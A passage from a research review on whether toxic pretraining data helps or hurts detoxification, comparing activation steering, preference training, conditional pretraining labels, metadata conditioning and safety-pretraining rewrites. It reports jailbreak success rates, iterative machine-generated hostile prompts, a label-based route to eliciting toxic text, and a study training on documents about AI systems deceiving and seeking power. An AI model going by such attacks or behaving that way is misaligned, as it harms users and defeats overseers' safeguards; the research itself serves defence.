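For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained models with the one-billion-parameter Olmo-1B design. They used the same amount of C4 each time and added enough 4chan text to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the mixture. The mixtures ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained two models on each. The 4chan text was real conversation from the forum's "politically incorrect" board, but the toxicity tests used non-conversational prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts.

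The 4chan posts had little effect on the models' general ability. Average scores on eight standard tests stayed between 51% and 52%. On MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, scores rose from 31.2% with no 4chan data to 32.8% with 20% 4chan data, then fell to 31.4% with 25% 4chan data. Li and colleagues think the forum may have added useful variety, but these differences are too small to show that it did.

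To measure how clearly the models represented toxicity, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's activations, to distinguish toxic ToxiGen statements from harmless ones. They trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens. On average, the probes were about 0.9 percentage points more accurate for the model trained on 25% 4chan data than for the model trained on none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The 4chan model also had more heads with unusually accurate probes, which matters because steering uses only the heads with the most accurate probes.

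Li and colleagues also looked up the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about six toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model. The 4chan model's list includes "stupid" and "mock", but also "Jew" and "Jews", so the direction may partly track which group a text mentions, a fault that toxicity classifiers also have.

Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy models, so these results don't show that toxicity was less entangled in the larger ones. Measuring it in a real language model would require knowing the directions of all the model's other features, and nobody has a complete list. A more accurate probe shows that toxic and harmless text are easier to separate, but the toxicity direction could still overlap with the direction of a useful feature.

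### Steering a model away from toxicity

Activation steering changes a model's output without changing its parameters. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) distinguishes it from methods that retrain the model and from those that control its choice of tokens during generation. Li and colleagues used a version called inference-time intervention. They picked 30 of the model's 384 attention heads and shifted the activations of each one at every step of generation. In simplified form, the shift is

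h′ = h − αv

where h is the head's original activation, v is the direction of toxicity and α is the strength of the push. They tried strengths of 4, 8 and 12, which the table calls weak, medium and strong. A stronger push removes more toxicity but also does more damage to the model's predictions.

They sampled 3,000 prompts from each benchmark and scored the continuations from 0 to 100 with Perspective. To check for damage, they measured the loss on ordinary web text. "Mixed" means the model trained with 10% 4chan data, and "RTP" stands for RealToxicityPrompts. Lower is better in every column.

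| Intervention | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, mixed | RTP, clean | RTP, mixed | Loss, clean | Loss, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Polite prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

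Without any intervention, the 4chan posts made the model more toxic. But the mixed model responded much more to every intervention. Weak steering cut its ToxiGen score by 33 points, compared with five for the clean model. Even a prompt asking for respectful and unbiased text made the mixed model less toxic than the clean one.

With weak steering, the mixed model also scored better on both benchmarks and had lower loss than MEDA and INST, two clean-data methods that label text as toxic or non-toxic during pretraining.

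### Comparing models at the same loss

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength isn't quite fair, because the same setting raised the mixed model's loss about twice as much. Medium steering raised it by 0.23, compared with 0.12 for the clean model, and strong steering raised it by 0.61 (equivalent to 84% higher perplexity), compared with 0.28. Some of the mixed model's lower toxicity may therefore come from steering that affected it more strongly, and the clean model could have been steered harder too.

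Comparing models with similar loss gives a better idea of what the 4chan data contributed. The mixed model under medium steering has a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 under strong steering. The mixed model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3), so at this level of loss the 4chan posts help on only one of the two benchmarks.

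The mixed model's advantage is clearer under gentler interventions. With weak steering, it has a lower loss than the clean model with medium steering (2.65 against 2.72), a much lower ToxiGen score and about the same RealToxicityPrompts score. With the polite prompt, both models have a loss of 2.62, and the mixed model is less toxic on both benchmarks. The mixed model's lowest toxicity scores, 2.6 and 7.1, came with a loss of 3.23. No clean model was steered hard enough to reach that loss, so there is no comparable clean result.

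The advantage may be larger on ToxiGen because its prompts concern minority groups, a frequent target on the 4chan board the added posts came from, while RealToxicityPrompts covers a wider range of web text. Li and colleagues also chose the 10% mixture because it had the lowest ToxiGen scores after steering, which makes it look slightly better on that benchmark than it is. If they steered with the probes they had trained on ToxiGen statements, both models would also do better on ToxiGen.

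The extra damage to the mixed model doesn't fit the theory well. If toxicity were less entangled with other features, pushing against it should disturb the rest of the model less. A difference in the scale of the two models' activations might explain the damage, since a setting of 8 may not push both equally hard. The mixed model was easier to detoxify in several of these comparisons, but they don't establish that lower entanglement was the reason.

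### Finetuning and preference training

Most developers rely on finetuning and preference training rather than steering, so Li and colleagues also tested both. They used general instruction data for finetuning and UltraFeedback, a general collection of ranked answers, for preference training. The table shows toxicity scores after each method.

| Share of 4chan | Finetuned, ToxiGen | Finetuned, RTP | Preference-trained, ToxiGen | Preference-trained, RTP |
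|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

The preference-training results are the best evidence for the idea. The model with 10% 4chan data was much less toxic than the clean model on both benchmarks, with almost the same loss (2.73 against 2.71). With 5%, the benefit was roughly half as large. After supervised finetuning alone, the 10% model was only about two points less toxic on each benchmark, a small difference given that each mixture had two training runs. But before finetuning it had been more toxic than the clean model, by 8 points on ToxiGen and 15 on RealToxicityPrompts.

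Preference training did surprisingly little for the clean model. Its ToxiGen score fell only from 41.4 to 38.9, and its RealToxicityPrompts score barely changed. A model that represents toxicity poorly may not be able to learn much about it from general ranked answers. A dataset with more examples aimed at abuse, which Li and colleagues didn't try, might then narrow the gap by teaching the clean model what it had missed.

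Without steering, computer-generated strings designed to make the models comply with 200 harmful requests succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the mixed one. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. The difference between the steered models is only 15 requests, which could easily be chance. Steering at that strength also damaged the mixed model much more, so it may have been worse at writing a usable answer.

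### Should developers add toxic data?

One study of small models is too little evidence for the "definitive answer" that Li and colleagues say they give on whether developers should filter toxic pretraining data. Olmo 3 was pretrained on more than 200 times as many tokens as their models, and that much text may contain enough abuse for a model to learn to represent it well without 4chan data. Li and colleagues also say that developers should find the right proportion of toxic data by experiment.

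The benefit also shrinks if there is too much toxic text. Toxicity after steering was lowest at 10% 4chan and rose beyond that, though it stayed below the clean model's level. Preference training shows a similar pattern, with the best results between 10% and 15%. But the models' ability to identify toxic statements kept improving as the share rose to 25%, so better recognition can't fully explain why these models are easier to detoxify. The theory also doesn't explain why the benefit peaks at around 10%.

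All the toxic text came from one extreme 4chan board, and the study didn't compare it with a politer forum. The 4chan posts are more informal, argumentative and conversational than C4, as well as more toxic. Adding 10% ordinary Reddit threads instead would show whether the benefit came from the toxicity or just from more conversation. A home-repair forum with occasional quarrels might teach a model more about where criticism becomes an insult than a board where nearly everyone is hostile, but this is untested.

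The experiment also added two billion tokens of 4chan to C4 rather than filtering a corpus. C4 had already been through a word filter, though Welbl and colleagues found that some toxic text remained in it. Removing abuse that occurs naturally in a corpus is a different choice from adding 4chan text. The results give a developer considering such removal a reason to test a lighter filter, but they don't show how much abuse to keep.

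Releasing such a model openly adds another risk, because anyone who downloads it can switch off the steering and get a model more toxic than one trained on clean data.

### Evidence from later studies

The closest independent result concerns AI misbehaviour rather than toxicity. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models, adding synthetic documents to the training data about AI systems that deceive people, seek power or otherwise act against their developers' wishes. They then gave every model the same finetuning and preference training. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option on test questions that offered two courses of action.

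| When the documents were added | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| During midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| In a short final stage | 73.5% | 45.7% |

The model that saw the documents throughout was worse than the baseline before post-training and better after it, much like the 4chan models. After post-training, it also chose the misaligned option less often than a model trained on data with most discussion of AI removed, which chose it 30.8% of the time. Tice and colleagues suggest that the effect Li and colleagues described may explain this. But when the documents came late, the models remained worse than the baseline after post-training. Timing may therefore matter, although the models that saw the documents throughout also saw about ten times as many of them.

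These results need replicating because each condition had only one training run. The model trained on the documents throughout also became less misaligned early in midtraining, while it was still training on them, and Tice and colleagues have no explanation for this. The documents were written for the experiment, so applying the result to hostile forum threads is an extrapolation.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that supports the same conclusion. Of the base models compared, the one pretrained only on safe text was the least safe.

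Some evidence also supports the link between probes and steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better for behaviours whose positive and negative examples are clearly separated in a model's activations. This fits the idea that a more distinct representation of toxicity makes steering easier. But the paper compares different behaviours, so it doesn't show that adding training data on one behaviour would make that behaviour easier to steer.

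Easier steering may have limited practical value. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites the AxBench benchmark, on which steering performed poorly compared with prompting and finetuning. For developers who doubt that steering is useful, Li and colleagues' results for prompting and preference training are more relevant because they don't depend on it.

Keeping harmful text in the pretraining data does not make safety training easier for every subject. Rathi and Radford found that removing medical tokens made refusals easier to teach, so the case for keeping harmful text is stronger for abusive conversation than for specialised technical material.

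Developers can also keep toxic text in the corpus without training the model to imitate it, as Coalson and colleagues did with IF-Guide. Li and colleagues didn't compare their approach with such a method, so it is unclear whether a model needs to be trained to imitate toxic text to represent it well.

Another possibility is to tell the model during training that the abuse was requested. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a test of this on real conversations from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The researchers finetuned a seven-billion-parameter base model to write 24,000 replies that were both persuasive and toxic. They tried five training prompts that explicitly asked for a mean or harassing reply, and four of them produced a model that scored lower for harassment than one trained with a comparison method. This was finetuning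 rather than pretraining, and it limited what the model learned from toxic conversation instead of making existing toxicity easier to remove.

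## Does labelling text during pretraining work better than correcting the model afterwards?

Developers can use something similar to the Change My View prompts throughout pretraining. They mark each passage as good or bad, and later ask the model for the good kind. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared this method, called conditional training, with four other ways of using feedback during pretraining. They concluded that using feedback from the start works much better than ordinary pretraining followed by correction. But the corrections they tested were much weaker than current post-training, so the result doesn't show that feedback during pretraining works better than current methods of correction.

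They call the approach pretraining with human feedback, but no person rated the training text. Automatic tools scored it.

### Six ways to learn from one forum post

Suppose someone in the boiler thread writes, "Check the relief valve first. Only an idiot would have missed it. If it drips, replace it." A classifier gives the three sentences toxicity scores of 0.0004, 0.95 and 0.0004. The reward R of a sentence is minus its toxicity score, so the insult has a reward of −0.95. Each method maximizes a different quantity. In the formulas, sᵢ is a sentence, xⱼ is a token in it, and every probability P is conditional on the preceding text.

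Ordinary pretraining maximises the log-probability of the whole post:

Σᵢ log P(sᵢ)

The insult counts as much as the advice, so the model learns to write both.

Filtering uses the same formula but drops documents whose sentences have too low an average reward. In the toxicity experiment, this meant dropping documents with an average toxicity score above 0.00078. The post averages 0.317, so the filter removes all of it, including the advice about the valve. A single sentence as toxic as the insult would be enough to remove a thread of 1,200 sentences, even if all the others scored zero. The model then trains on the remaining documents more than once, so that it trains on as many tokens as the other models.

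Conditional training keeps the whole post and puts a marker cᵢ in front of each sentence:

Σᵢ log P(cᵢ, sᵢ)

The two pieces of advice get a good marker and the insult gets a bad one. The model still learns to write the insult, but only after a bad marker. When people use the model, the developer starts the text with a good marker and stops the model from producing a bad one. Korbak and colleagues left about 1% of sentences unmarked, which slightly improved the model's general ability.

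The threshold for a bad marker was even lower, at 0.00056, or about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being toxic. Many sentences with a bad marker must therefore have been harmless. A sentence counted as "good" only if the classifier rated it almost certainly non-toxic, which is a stricter standard than politeness.

Unlikelihood training learns the advice in the ordinary way and pushes the model away from the insult:

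Σ_good log P(sᵢ) + α Σ_bad Σⱼ log(1 − P(xⱼ))

Here α sets the weight of the penalty. If the model gives a token of the insult a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 2.3, while for a token at 0.01 it is only 0.01. The model becomes less likely to write "idiot" in that position, but also less likely to write the harmless words "an" and "would".

Reward-weighted regression trains on every sentence but gives the worse ones less weight:

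Σᵢ exp(R(sᵢ)/β) log P(sᵢ)

The setting β controls how much the reward matters. In the toxicity experiment it was 1, which gives the advice a weight of almost 1 and the insult 0.39. No reward can be lower than −1, so even the most toxic sentence keeps 37% of its weight, and the model still learns to write it.

Advantage-weighted regression compares the reward with an estimate, V, that the model makes as it reads:

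α Σᵢ Σⱼ exp((R(sᵢ) − V(xⱼ))/β) log P(xⱼ) − (1 − α) Σᵢ Σⱼ (V(xⱼ) − R(sᵢ))²

The second part trains the estimate, and α now sets the balance between the two parts. If the estimate V is −0.3 throughout the post, the weights are 1.35 for the advice and 0.52 for the insult. The difference shrinks as the estimate improves. If the estimate for the insult is −0.90, the insult's weight rises to 0.95, close to that of well-estimated advice. A perfect estimate would make every weight equal, as in ordinary training.

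### Small models and three tasks

Korbak and colleagues trained a new model with each method on each of three tasks. The models used the GPT-2 small design, with 124 million parameters, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, which is roughly the best amount for a model of that size according to earlier research on scaling.

- For toxicity, they drew 1.95 million documents from the Pile and scored each sentence with Detoxify.
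- For personal data, they used documents from the same source and a tool that detects names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details.
- For code style, they used 1.5 million Python files and a tool that counts violations of PEP 8, the language's style guide.

None of this is a conversational corpus, so applying the results to forum threads is an extrapolation.

To measure behaviour, they had each model write 4,096 short passages without a prompt and scored these with the same tools. To measure general ability, they estimated how far each model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, using 4,096 samples of GPT-3's writing:

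D = (1/N) Σₙ log (P_GPT-3(xₙ) / P_model(xₙ))

Lower is better. This measure favours ordinary training, because GPT-3 was itself the product of it. For code, the comparison model was OpenAI's Codex.

Conditional training reduced average toxicity from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and stayed closer to GPT-3 than the other feedback methods. On personal data and code style, no other feedback method both reduced the unwanted behaviour more and stayed closer to GPT-3. Filtering came first or second at reducing the unwanted behaviour, and beat conditional training on code style. But on personal data and code, it reduced general ability more than any other method. Both methods' scores were still improving when training ended.

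Unlikelihood training worked well against toxicity but helped only slightly on the other two tasks. The two regression methods did little on any of the three. The weights in the worked example suggest that they did little against toxicity because most of the toxic text kept much of its original weight in training.

Korbak and colleagues also tested ability by finetuning the toxicity and personal-data models on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. An untrained model scores 53.4.

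| Pretraining method | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Conditional training had almost no downside here. The two regression methods scored very low on toxicity, but this may have little to do with the methods. For that task, both used batches 16 times as large as the other methods, so they updated their parameters a sixteenth as often over the same text. On personal data, they used the same batch size as the rest and scored about as well. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence against reward weighting than it looks.

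Conditional training also slightly beat ordinary training at predicting the last word of a passage. It did less well on programming problems, where most of the feedback methods fell behind ordinary training. Only filtering caught up, and it did so when each model had 100 attempts per problem. None of the models degenerated badly, but conditional training and filtering made their word choice a little less varied, and the other three methods made them repeat themselves slightly more.

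### Ten rounds of hostile prompts

Korbak and colleagues tested how the models responded to provocation, using OpenAI's InstructGPT to generate attacks. They started with a pool of prompts and scored each by the average toxicity of 512 replies. They then gave InstructGPT four of these prompts, favouring those with the highest scores, and had it write 20 more like them. They repeated this for ten rounds and ran the whole procedure ten times for each model. They tested personal data and code style in the same way.

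After ten rounds, conditional training's scores for toxicity and personal data were still up to ten times lower than ordinary training's. But under every method, scores kept worsening from round to round with no clear sign of levelling off, so a more persistent attacker would presumably have worsened them further.

Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal data. The most effective prompt against it produced replies with an average toxicity of 0.008, compared with 0.16 for conditional training and 0.96 for ordinary training. Conditional training also compares less well with ordinary training in extreme cases than on average, which matters to a developer worried about the single worst leak. The most effective prompt for extracting personal data scored 0.058 against the conditionally trained model (a row of invented email addresses)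 and 0.036 against the ordinary one. On code style the figures were 0.71 and 0.41, although these scores include the attacker's own code.

### Labels from the start or only at the end

To compare early feedback with later correction, Korbak and colleagues switched ordinary models to one of the feedback methods after 50% or 90% of their training. Switching at 50% left about 1.66 billion tokens for correction, and switching at 90% left about 330 million.

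Conditional training from the start gave better scores on all three tasks than adding labels only for the last half or last tenth of training. On personal data, where lower is better, the final scores were 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 for the last half and 0.0023 for the last tenth. Korbak and colleagues describe the advantage over the shortest correction as two- to threefold, but the ratio of these scores is about 1.8. They also report a large gap on toxicity. Under attack, the model trained with labels throughout took ten rounds to reach the personal-data score that a corrected model reached after one.

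These results can't separate the effect of the labels' timing from the effect of their number. The model with labels throughout was trained on twice as many labelled tokens as one corrected model and ten times as many as the other. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment depends closely on how much feedback a model receives. Showing that early labels are worth more than late ones would require giving several models the same number of labelled tokens at different points in training.

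The shortest correction was also at a disadvantage because the model had never seen the good and bad markers and had to learn what they meant. Its behaviour and ability got worse for the first 100 million tokens after the switch, nearly a third of its correction training. In another way the comparison favoured correction, because even 10% of training is far more than developers usually use for finetuning. Korbak and colleagues cite examples between 0.1% and 1.6%.

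A bigger limitation is that correction meant only further training on the same kind of web text or code, now with labels, weights or a filter. It didn't include training on examples of good answers or on pairs of better and worse ones. Korbak and colleagues did try reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but left it out because it didn't match supervised finetuning. A model with 124 million parameters may be too weak a starting point for it. Developers now rely on reinforcement learning and preference training, so the comparison omits the most important alternative. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), concludes more cautiously that early feedback tends to be more effective than feedback used only in supervised finetuning.

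The thirteenfold drop in toxicity is probably also overstated, because Detoxify both labelled the training text and scored the model's outputs. IF-Guide's improvement shrank by more than half when a second classifier scored the outputs. Conditional training's improvement might shrink less, but Korbak and colleagues don't report results from a second classifier.

Their method scores each sentence on its own, so in a real thread, a polite reply that endorses an insult would get a good marker. A model trained on many such exchanges could learn that polite agreement is a good response to an insult.

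### Toxicity labels in plain English

A label can also be an ordinary sentence. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues tested two kinds of label in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), using NVIDIA models with up to 8.3 billion parameters. The models trained on up to 300 billion tokens, about 90 times as many as Korbak and colleagues used. Most of the text came from web pages, with some from books, news and technical writing. Prabhumoye and colleagues split it into 2,000-token samples and scored each with Perspective.

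In MEDA, a toxic sample (with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more) begins with "toxicity: 0.5" and a clean one (below 0.1) with "toxicity: 0.1". INST instead uses a phrase such as "This is a toxic post" or "This is a non-toxic post". Samples with scores in between have no label. The researchers also left some toxic and clean samples unlabelled so that the model would work without labels too. With INST, about 65% of the text was unchanged.

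They compared these models with one trained on data in which they had replaced the toxic samples with clean ones. The table shows how often a model wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, over about 100,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Training and prompt | 357 million parameters | 1.3 billion | 8.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35% | 37% | 35% |
| Toxic samples replaced | 30% | 31% | 28% |
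| MEDA, no label in prompt | 31% | 34% | – |
| MEDA, clean label in prompt | 17% | 16% | – |
| INST, no label in prompt | 33% | 34% | 30% |
| INST, clean label in prompt | 14% | 14% | 11% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from putting the clean label in the prompt. Without it, the labelled models were slightly more toxic than the filtered one. Labels in the training data seem to give the developer a way to control toxicity, but only if someone adds the label to the prompt. Prabhumoye and colleagues didn't report what happens when an ordinary model gets the same prompt, so we can't tell how much of the drop in toxicity required labelled pretraining.

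They do compare INST with methods for correcting a finished model. One such method finetunes a model on non-toxic text it has written itself. In a model with 357 million parameters, this cut the chance of toxic output by 38% and raised perplexity by 9%, while INST cut it by 60% and raised perplexity by 0.85%. Another method, DExperts, steers each choice of token using two extra models. It did slightly better than INST on toxicity (69.5% against 63.5%) but lowered accuracy on general tests by 15%, compared with 1.3% for INST. The figures for the later methods come from a separate study that may have used an earlier version of Perspective, so small differences mean little. The larger gaps in perplexity and accuracy are harder to dismiss. Neither method is preference training, so that comparison is missing here as well.

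The labels didn't make the models worse at recognising abuse. At 8.3 billion parameters, the INST model scored 61.7 on average at detecting offensive posts, the filtered model 61.0 and the ordinary one 54.7, where guessing would score 50. The smaller models mostly scored too close to guessing to show whether the labels had an effect. Filtering caused no loss in the largest model, although Longpre and colleagues' filters had reduced toxicity identification. Replacing the deleted text with clean text, instead of leaving the corpus smaller, may explain the different results.

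The labels may have been poor, and more accurate ones might have worked even better. If Perspective already had the length limit that Hartmann and colleagues describe, it scored only about the first sixteenth of each sample, so many labels would be based on just the opening paragraph.

These details also affect the comparison in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, where a model trained partly on 4chan and then gently steered did better than MEDA and INST. Li and colleagues describe MEDA as attaching the exact score to each text. Prabhumoye and colleagues had found that exact scores cut the chance of toxic output by only 7%, compared with 36% for the version with two fixed values. Li and colleagues also applied the labels to C4, where only about 0.6% of documents score 0.5 or more, compared with 4.1% of samples in the NVIDIA corpus, so the model had few toxic examples from which to learn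 what the labels meant. Their result is therefore weak evidence against labelling a corpus with a realistic amount of abuse.

Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that plain-English labels create a security risk, since anyone who can write "This is a toxic post" in a prompt can ask for toxic text. A developer who runs the model can block a special marker, as Korbak and colleagues did, but can hardly block every way of rewording a plain-English label.

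### Labelling text by its source

A web page's address can serve as a label, so labelling doesn't always require a classifier. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters, putting the website's name in front of each document for the first 90% of training and leaving it out for the last 10%. Their main aim was efficiency, and a model with 1.6 billion parameters matched the average test score of a normally trained one with 33% less data.

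To measure toxicity, they followed the procedure of Korbak and colleagues, used Detoxify to score the text, and started each passage with Wikipedia's address. With the address, the labelled model was several times less toxic than an ordinary model without a prompt. This is a useful partial replication because Detoxify wasn't used to choose the labels. They also tested the ordinary model with Wikipedia's address, a control that the INST study lacks. The address made that model less toxic too, though not by as much, so some of the effect of a label doesn't depend on labelled pretraining.

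The source label affected the model's accuracy as well as its tone. On common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9% when the question followed a trivia website's address, 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with 4chan's. Developers who use labels to control tone should therefore check whether the labels also change accuracy.

The unlabelled final stage was necessary. A model that had seen addresses on every document did badly without them, and its score on the harder school science questions fell from 42.7% to 28.8%. This matters to developers who want to pretrain with labels and then hand the model to a normal post-training team.

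For forum data, the obvious source label is the name of the subforum. Castillo and colleagues mention that such names were already used to control the output of CTRL, an early language model. They take no extra work to collect, but they're crude. In the home-repair forum, the patient explanation of the relief valve and the quarrel below it would get the same label.

### Keeping the label out of the user's reach

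All of these labels sit in the same stream of text as whatever the user writes, which may help to explain why hostile prompts can overcome them. Castillo and colleagues describe the problem with a model that has learned from both Wikipedia and Reddit. If nobody tells the model which kind of text it is writing, it has to infer the source f from the context:

P(next token | context) = Σ_f P(next token | context, f) × P(f | context)

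A user who writes a few Reddit-like sentences raises the second probability for Reddit, and the model starts writing in that style. A label is meant to fix f in advance, so that it no longer depends on the user's text. But if the label is only a few tokens at the top of a long conversation, the model may give it less and less weight.

Their solution is to put the labels in a separate part of the network that the main model can read but user text can't change. They used 844 labels for features of the text, rather than one good-or-bad marker, and derived them from the internal activations of another language model. They trained a three-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, this way on educational web pages, then tested whether it would keep expressing a requested concept, such as a topic, while an attacker added text to the prompt to suppress that concept. Their experiments did not involve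 toxicity or forum threads.

For comparison, they took Pythia, an ordinary model of similar size, and finetuned it on the same kind of steered conversations that Mancelle-3B had seen in its own post-training. This is close to a direct test of early against late control. Before any attack, one of the two finetuned versions of Pythia followed the requested concept more strongly than Mancelle-3B did. Under attack the order reversed:

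| Model | Concept score kept, prompts from a language model | Concepts broken by a trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, labels fitted from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| Mancelle-3B, labels from a description | 88% | 1 of 33 |
| Pythia, finetuned to follow an instruction | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Pythia, finetuned to follow a list of features | 73% | 11 of 33 |

Mancelle-3B and Pythia differ in data and design, not only in when they learned to use the labels. Castillo and colleagues therefore also trained a 400-million-parameter version of Mancelle and an ordinary model of the same size, using the same data and recipe. After attacks on the prompt, the labelled model scored between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2 for expressing the concept, while the ordinary model scored no more than 0.83 with any steering method. This is good evidence that labelled pretraining with a separate channel makes control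 harder to override, but it doesn't show how much the labels and the channel each contribute. An attacker who could alter the model's internal activations still weakened the control about as easily as in the other models.

The amount of computing needed for labelling depends on the tool that produces the labels. Korbak and colleagues say it is low, which is true for simple toxicity labels on a large model. A classifier the size of Detoxify would add about 0.1% to the computing needed to train a 32-billion-parameter model, assuming that a training step takes three times as much computing as running the model on the same text. Castillo and colleagues ran a four-billion-parameter model over their data to find its features. This took only 5% to 10% of their computing budget because they trained on the same labelled text nearly ten times. They estimate that with fresh text throughout, labelling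 would need about half as much computing as pretraining.

### Control tokens in Google's models

Google has used labels in at least two generations of models. Korbak and colleagues report that Google got good results on toxicity in PaLM 2 (2023) by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data. That fits the INST experiments, in which about a third of the text had a label.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists "conditional pre-training" among the model's safety measures, but does not describe the labels or report how much they helped. It also lists dataset filtering, supervised finetuning, reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback, and filters on the finished product. Google evidently uses labelling to supplement later correction, and the card still names attacks that get around the model's safeguards as one of its main risks.

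## Can harmful text be rewritten or annotated instead of removed?

A label identifies the kind of text a model is reading but doesn't change the text. Developers can also have another language model rewrite the harmful parts, or they can insert warnings throughout them. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined both methods to train SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Its corpus consisted of educational web pages, programming questions and answers, mathematics and machine-written teaching material, so applying the results to forum threads is an extrapolation.

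### Scoring and rewriting

A GPT-4 model first read a sample of web pages and gave each a harm score from 0 to 5, with a short reason. Maini and colleagues trained a small classifier on 10,000 of these examples and also had a larger language model score the text directly. They kept whichever score was higher, which catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text by mistake. The treatment then depended on the score:

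- They left text with a score of 0 unchanged.
- For scores of 1 to 3, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the text and explained why the subject was sensitive. Twelve different prompts asked for formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures, and the result came to more than 100 billion tokens.
- For scores of 4 and 5, the text became a harmful request followed by a polite refusal, with a reason and sometimes a better suggestion. The researchers gave the speakers various names and occupations, so that the model wouldn't link refusing to one format.
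- They also had Llama turn these refusals into articles about why the behaviour is wrong, which they call moral education.

Suppose someone in the boiler thread had posted this:

> Dripping valve? lol just screw a plug in it, mine's been fine for years. Plumbers only say replace it cos they think you're thick.

An invented rewrite in the style of the second step might read:

> Plugging a dripping relief valve is dangerous, although some homeowners do it. The valve releases water when the pressure gets too high, and a boiler with a blocked valve can burst. A heating engineer should replace a faulty valve.

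The rewrite is more useful to someone who has a boiler. It also reads like a leaflet, partly because Maini and colleagues wanted every sentence to be safe when read on its own. It leaves out the joke, the boast, the grudge against plumbers, and any sign that one person was answering another.

Rewriting can also lose facts. In an example from Maini and colleagues' paper, a web page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. Llama turned it into a conversation between a child and a parent. The printed excerpt explains that lynching was connected to racism, but it omits the town, the year and the souvenir trade, and it describes the victims hanging from trees, which the original doesn't mention. The full conversation is longer, so it may include some of the missing details.

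### Harmfulness tags and SafeBeam

The last step adds a special tag to text that scored as unsafe. Maini and colleagues inserted it at random positions, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length, or about 100 tags in a 2,000-token passage. They never put it in safe text. The model learns to predict the tag like any other token, so the probability it gives to the tag is a running estimate of how harmful the text is.

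SafeBeam uses that estimate while the model writes. It modifies beam search, a standard method that keeps several partial answers, extends each with likely next tokens and retains the k most probable results. For each extended answer y, SafeBeam first calculates

P(tag | prompt, y)

and discards the half of the candidates with the highest values. It then keeps the k most probable of the rest. If four candidates have tag probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.60, the last two go, even if they were the most fluent. The cut-off is relative, so half the candidates survive even when all of them are harmful.

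### Attack rates before and after harmless finetuning

Maini and colleagues gave an ordinary model and a safety-pretrained one the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals. They then finetuned both on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems unrelated to safety. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful prompts.

| Model | Base model | After safety finetuning | After maths finetuning |
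|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

The abstract of *Safety Pretraining* reports a fall in attack success from 38.8% to 8.4%. Those figures come from the last column, after the maths finetuning, and roughly half of the fall is due to SafeBeam rather than the training data. Right after safety finetuning, the two models were almost equally safe. The effect of their different pretraining reappeared only after finetuning on maths problems had weakened their refusals.

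Maini and colleagues call the increase in the safety-pretrained model's attack rate after harmless finetuning marginal, but without SafeBeam the rate rose from 0.7% to 23.0%. Their data made the model more resistant to the effects of this finetuning, but it was still far from safe afterward.

They also built up the training data one step at a time and measured the attack rate after maths finetuning, without SafeBeam:

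| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Everything, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
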